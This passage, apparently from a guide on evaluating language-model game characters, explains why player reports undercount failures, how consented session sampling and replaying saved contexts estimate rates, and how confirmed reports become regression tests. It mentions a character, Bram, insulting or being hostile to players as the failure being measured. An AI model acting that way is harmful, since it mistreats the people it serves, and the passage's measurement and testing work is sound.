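However, player reports undercount failures. Many players won't stop in the middle of a fight to fill in a form, and few complain about cold remarks or ignored questions. Suppose Bram insults somebody in 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, and players report 2% of those 1,000. The studio would receive 20 reports, giving an insult rate of 0.02% when the true rate is 1%.

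The studio could estimate how much it is missing by reviewing a random sample of sessions from players who have agreed to this. If 10 of 1,000 sessions contained an insult, the rate would be about 1%, with considerable uncertainty because of the sample size. The sample would also exclude players who refused permission, and they might behave differently.

A studio can still use players' comments to understand what the numbers don't explain. Researchers analysed player feedback on *Vaudeville*, a commercial game whose characters run on a language model, and turned their findings into guidelines for designers. Such a study can show what players enjoyed or found annoying but, like the screenshots from *Where Winds Meet*, it can't give a failure rate.

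For each report, the studio should save the system prompt, the recent chat, the game events, the model version and anything a filter blocked, if the players have agreed. It can then generate the reply 100 more times from the same context. If Bram is hostile in 40 of those replies, the prompt or the context probably needs fixing. If Bram is hostile in none, the studio may have found a rare failure, or the saved context may be missing something the live game sent.

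The studio can then turn each confirmed report into a permanent test. It should run all of these tests whenever it changes the prompt, the game code or the filters, and whenever the supplier updates the model.
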